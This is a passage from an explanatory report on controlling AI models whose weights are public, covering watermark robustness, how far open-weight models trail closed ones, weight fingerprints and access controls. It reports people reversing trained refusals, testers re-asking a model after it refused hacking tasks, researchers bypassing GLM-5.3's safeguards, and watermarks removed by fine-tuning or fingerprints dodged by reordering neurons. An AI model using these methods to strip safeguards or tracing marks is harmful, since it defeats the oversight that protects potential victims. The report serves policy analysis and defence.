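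Garg, Gunn and Wang (2025), in *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes*, proved that almost no general-purpose cryptographic tool can be turned by standard methods into a code that tolerates a fixed share of random errors. One-way functions are enough only if the tolerated share shrinks as the code gets longer. So a developer who wants a mark to survive heavy editing has to rely on more specialised assumptions instead of better-tested tools. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (August 2026) still gave the strong version of LPN as the basis for these codes.

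The codes themselves may also have weaknesses. *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2025) describes an attack on the robustness of codes like Christ and Gunn's, using changes designed to exploit the structure of their errors.

The proofs for text measure edits by counting changed symbols, so even if every assumption holds, they may not cover a paraphrase, which can change most of the symbols without altering the meaning. *CORE-BREW* (2026), which presents a text watermark designed for moderate edits, describes surviving any rewrite that keeps the meaning as still an open problem for watermarks based on word choice.

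Some designers have tried to tie an image's watermark to what the image shows, so that a forger can't reuse it for a different scene. *Lossless Reversible Watermarking for AIGC with Applications in Authentication* (2026) reports that one such scheme, SEAL, derives its mark from a caption of the image, but that attackers have found a way past its check. The paper's own method instead lets an investigator recover the original image and compare it with the altered one.

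## Models whose weights anyone can download

Every step from testing to tracing depends on a company between the user and the model that checks the user's passport, keeps the logs and adds the watermark. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, there may be no such company. In the hospital booking system example, the burglar could use a downloaded model to write the same program without stealing a login or inventing a firm.

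### What is left of each step

| Step | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Capability tests | Still possible, but a worrying result comes too late to withhold the model |
| Capability level | A regulator can assign one, but users can then add tools or train the model further |
| Identity check | Possible only where people download the file or rent computers to run it |
| Usage declaration | At most, terms in a copyright licence that the owner has to enforce |
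| Usage logs | None, unless the user chooses to keep them |
| Marks on outputs | Only marks built into the weights |
| Tracing | May lead to the model, but rarely to the user |

Output filters do no better. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer who publishes weights permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Trained refusals stay in the file, but people who have the weights can often reverse them easily. CAISI (2026) likewise notes that people who host GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, can get around its safeguards however well those resist jailbreaks. Sometimes users don't need to retrain a model to get past its refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers just asked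 again.

So open weights are a problem for access control, but they are no argument for going back to filters.

Open-weight models also have benefits that a hosted model can't match. A hospital can run one on its own machines, so it doesn't have to send an AI company a list of its unpatched software flaws. Nobody else can switch the model off either, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access to theirs in June 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases where there is no signal, using a model small enough to run on a phone.

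### How far open-weight models are behind

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the first day a publicly available closed model reached a given score and the release of each major open-weight model that matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December no better open-weight model had come out, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

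The gap looks longer in cybersecurity. AISI found a gap of four to seven months between Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and closed models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 did better on short tasks than on simulated attacks against a whole network, where it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models.

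These estimates depend heavily on the tests used. CAISI found the opposite pattern for GLM-5.2, which was about four months behind in cybersecurity and six months behind overall. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. Public questions can leak into training data, so the estimate from private benchmarks is probably more accurate.

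All these gaps start on the day a closed model became available. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A regulator that examined models before release would therefore have more time than the published gaps suggest.

### What a few months are worth

The best argument for a licence that only delays a capability's spread is that defenders get to use the capability first, as they did when Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before a comparable open-weight model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. GLM-5.3 can also build complete exploits by itself. Fasano and colleagues wrote the paper for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's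 developer, Z.ai, but they report that CAISI also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the repair. Suppose defenders find flaws at a steady rate during a head start of L months, and each repair takes r months to reach users. The share of those flaws closed in time is

(L − r) / L.

With a five-month head start and a three-month repair time, that share is 40%. If the head start shrinks to four months, the share falls to 25%. If the head start stays at five months but defenders cut the repair time to one month, the share rises to 80%. Paying for faster repairs could therefore help defenders more than a stricter licence.

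Security fixes can also help attackers. Mozilla publishes changes to Firefox's code before the updated browser reaches users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave these fixes to GLM-5.3, which worked out the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. A victim only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. Using a head start to produce thousands of fixes therefore gives attackers thousands of clues, so software makers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

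In June 2026, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, performed like closed models that were weaker than Mythos. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature in arguing that month that open-weight models had nearly caught up, so the delay mattered little and debating access to Mythos was pointless.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that if the weights of Mythos had become public in April, attacks would have increased but society would have been more or less fine. His evidence was that little had visibly changed more than a month after GLM-5.3's release. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks came in late October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but admitted he was nervous about it.

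The quiet weeks after GLM-5.3's release are weak evidence about April, because defenders had spent the months in between repairing software. One would expect a quiet release if the head start worked or if the danger had been exaggerated all along, and the public record is not enough to tell which explanation is right. A delay is probably worthwhile in cybersecurity, where a repair can reach millions of computers in a day. It would help less in biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine normally takes much longer than the gaps measured so far.

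A licence in one country also has limited reach. If the United States had refused to let Amazon publish Ergo, people could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher. US licences can delay the spread of a capability mainly by controlling closed models that are ahead of the downloadable ones. They might also lengthen that lead if stricter account checks made distillation harder, since Anthropic accused Kimi's developer, Moonshot, and other companies of copying Claude's answers.

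### Marks built into the weights

Someone who downloads a model also controls the program that picks its words, and can delete the code that adds the watermark. An open-weight model therefore needs a watermark in the weights themselves, so that the word probabilities it produces already contain the pattern.

Stable Signature, which Fernandez and colleagues presented in 2023, watermarks images by retraining the last part of the generator, which turns a compressed description into pixels. The next year, Hu and colleagues removed the watermark by retraining the same part, without making the images noticeably worse.

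For text, Gu and colleagues trained a model on a watermarked model's answers until it produced the watermark on its own. After further training on ordinary text, it stopped producing the watermark.

That is a serious weakness because people constantly modify open-weight models for innocent reasons. Gloaguen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, sorted these changes into four kinds:

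- Quantization stores each weight less precisely, so the model needs less memory.
- Pruning sets some weights to zero.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more models.
- Fine-tuning trains the model further, for example on medical questions.

*OpenStamp*, a more recent scheme, shows what each change can do. Its detector compares the original model with the marked one. For each word it computes

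ln(p_marked / p_original),

where the two p's are the probabilities that the marked and original models give that word, and adds up the results. If the average is 0.05 per word, a 200-word answer scores 10, which means the marked model was about 22,000 times as likely to write it. Fine-tuning changes the probabilities in ways that have nothing to do with the mark, so the evidence shrinks.

In *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026) measured watermark evidence after modifying two open-weight models with about 7 billion parameters each. *OpenMarkX* (2025) tested its own watermark, OpenMark, and several rivals after training a model on mathematics problems, using a false positive rate of 1%.

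| Mark | Change to the model | Marked texts detected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenStamp | Quantization, or pruning 30% of weights | 85.6% to 94.8% |
| OpenStamp | 500 steps of fine-tuning | 28.8% on one model, 11.6% on the other |
| OpenMark | 300 steps of fine-tuning | 43% |
| OpenMark | 1,500 steps of fine-tuning | 17% |
| Best of OpenMark's rivals | 1,500 steps of fine-tuning | 8% |

The marks survive compression fairly well and fine-tuning badly. Fine-tuning is also cheap. *OpenStamp* (2026) ran up to 2,500 steps on about 60 million tokens, and every mark it tested weakened, though its own held up best. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that takes about

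6 × (7 × 10^9) × (6 × 10^7) ≈ 2.5 × 10^18 operations,

or several hours on one data-centre chip.

Some results are more hopeful. *MarkTune* (2025) trains a model to strengthen its watermark while keeping its writing close to a high-quality reference, and reports that the watermark is very robust to changes in the weights. *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first text watermark designed to survive merging. It finds that merging a marked model with its unmarked original is close to the worst case, which makes sense because averaging their weights cuts every change the watermark made in half. A developer who wants the watermark to last should therefore never publish the unmarked version.

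But these papers mostly test their own designs, and paraphrasing the output could remove even a mark that survived every change to the weights. The developer also has to be willing to add a mark. The EU's marking duty covers open-source systems, but a user outside the EU can download an older, unmarked model and keep it indefinitely.

### Fingerprints that identify a model's ancestor

A model fingerprint shows which model another was derived from. It could help a regulator establish that an unlicensed product is a retrained copy of a restricted model, or help a developer recognise stolen weights.

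If investigators have the weights of both the original and the suspect model, they can compare them directly. Two models trained separately from different random starting points have very different weights, while a fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its original. If investigators can only send the suspect model questions, they need a fingerprint in its behaviour, which the developer can create before release by training the model to give odd answers to a few secret prompts. Suppose the developer uses ten such prompts, and four still work after somebody has fine-tuned the model. If an unrelated model would give each expected answer once in 1,000 tries, the chance of it matching at least four is about one in 5 billion.

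*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) describes a hidden signature for stolen models. The owner picks R weights at random in one layer and changes each by

γ = 6σ/√R,

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. In a simplified version, a secret key decides whether each change is up or down. To check a suspect file, the owner multiplies each chosen weight by +1 or −1 according to the key and adds them up. In an unmarked model the total varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ√R. The signature adds Rγ, or 6σ√R, which puts it about six standard deviations above chance. With 10,000 chosen weights, each one moves by only 6% of σ.

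The method also points the signature away from the direction in which a sample of training text would push the weights, so that fine-tuning is less likely to erase it. Tests on a single layer suggested that the owner could still identify the model after further training. However, a careful thief could reorder the neurons inside a layer, which moves the weights to new positions without changing the model's answers. The owner would then have to work out the original order before looking for the signature.

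Fingerprints have two larger limits. A model distilled from another has its own weights, so comparing the two models' files won't reveal the copying. And a match identifies the model but doesn't help find the person who used it.

### The control points that remain

The strongest control left is the developer's decision to publish the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary guardrails with the registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require. The two weeks of extra work seem to have achieved little, since Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the released model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

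The website that hosts the file can also control access to it. Some model-sharing sites let developers gate a download, so that people have to give their details or accept terms first. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes how Hugging Face, the largest such site, handled an early case. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained an open model on posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan, let it post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded it to Hugging Face. The site's chief executive first proposed keeping the model online but adding more warnings and removing the feature that let visitors try it in a browser. Staff later blocked access completely, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

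Gorwa and Veale agree that models are tools, but point out that models can also contain content, such as text memorised in training. Removing a model is therefore a form of content moderation, applied to a file that people can use to generate any number of posts. Removal works best against casual misuse. Someone who wants sexual images of a classmate may give up if the popular sites remove the models made for that purpose, but a determined attacker needs only one surviving copy. Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on 4chan.

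Running a large model also takes hardware that few people own. GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each, ten times the memory of a top gaming graphics card. Many users will have to rent hardware from a cloud company, which could check who they are. In 2023 Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require such checks for customers developing advanced AI. Ansari thinks the idea could extend to running models, but says it would be harder to apply because people run models through huge numbers of small, automated requests, while a training run is one long job for a large, identifiable customer.

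The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would have made US cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. The reporting requirement depended on Executive Order 14110, since revoked, while the identity checks came from an order President Trump signed in January 2021. Even if it had taken effect, the rule would not have covered customers who rented from foreign companies. Cloud checks, like licences, would also only delay access to powerful models. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models from a year or less earlier.

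Governments can also restrict who uses open-weight models. Mozilla's September 2026 edition notes that Washington had recently debated a ban and decided against it. The Record reported that on 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees recommended a narrower measure, which would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. This could protect a government office from a model with hidden flaws, and it might reduce demand for Chinese models among companies that want federal contracts. It would not stop criminals from running the same models at home.
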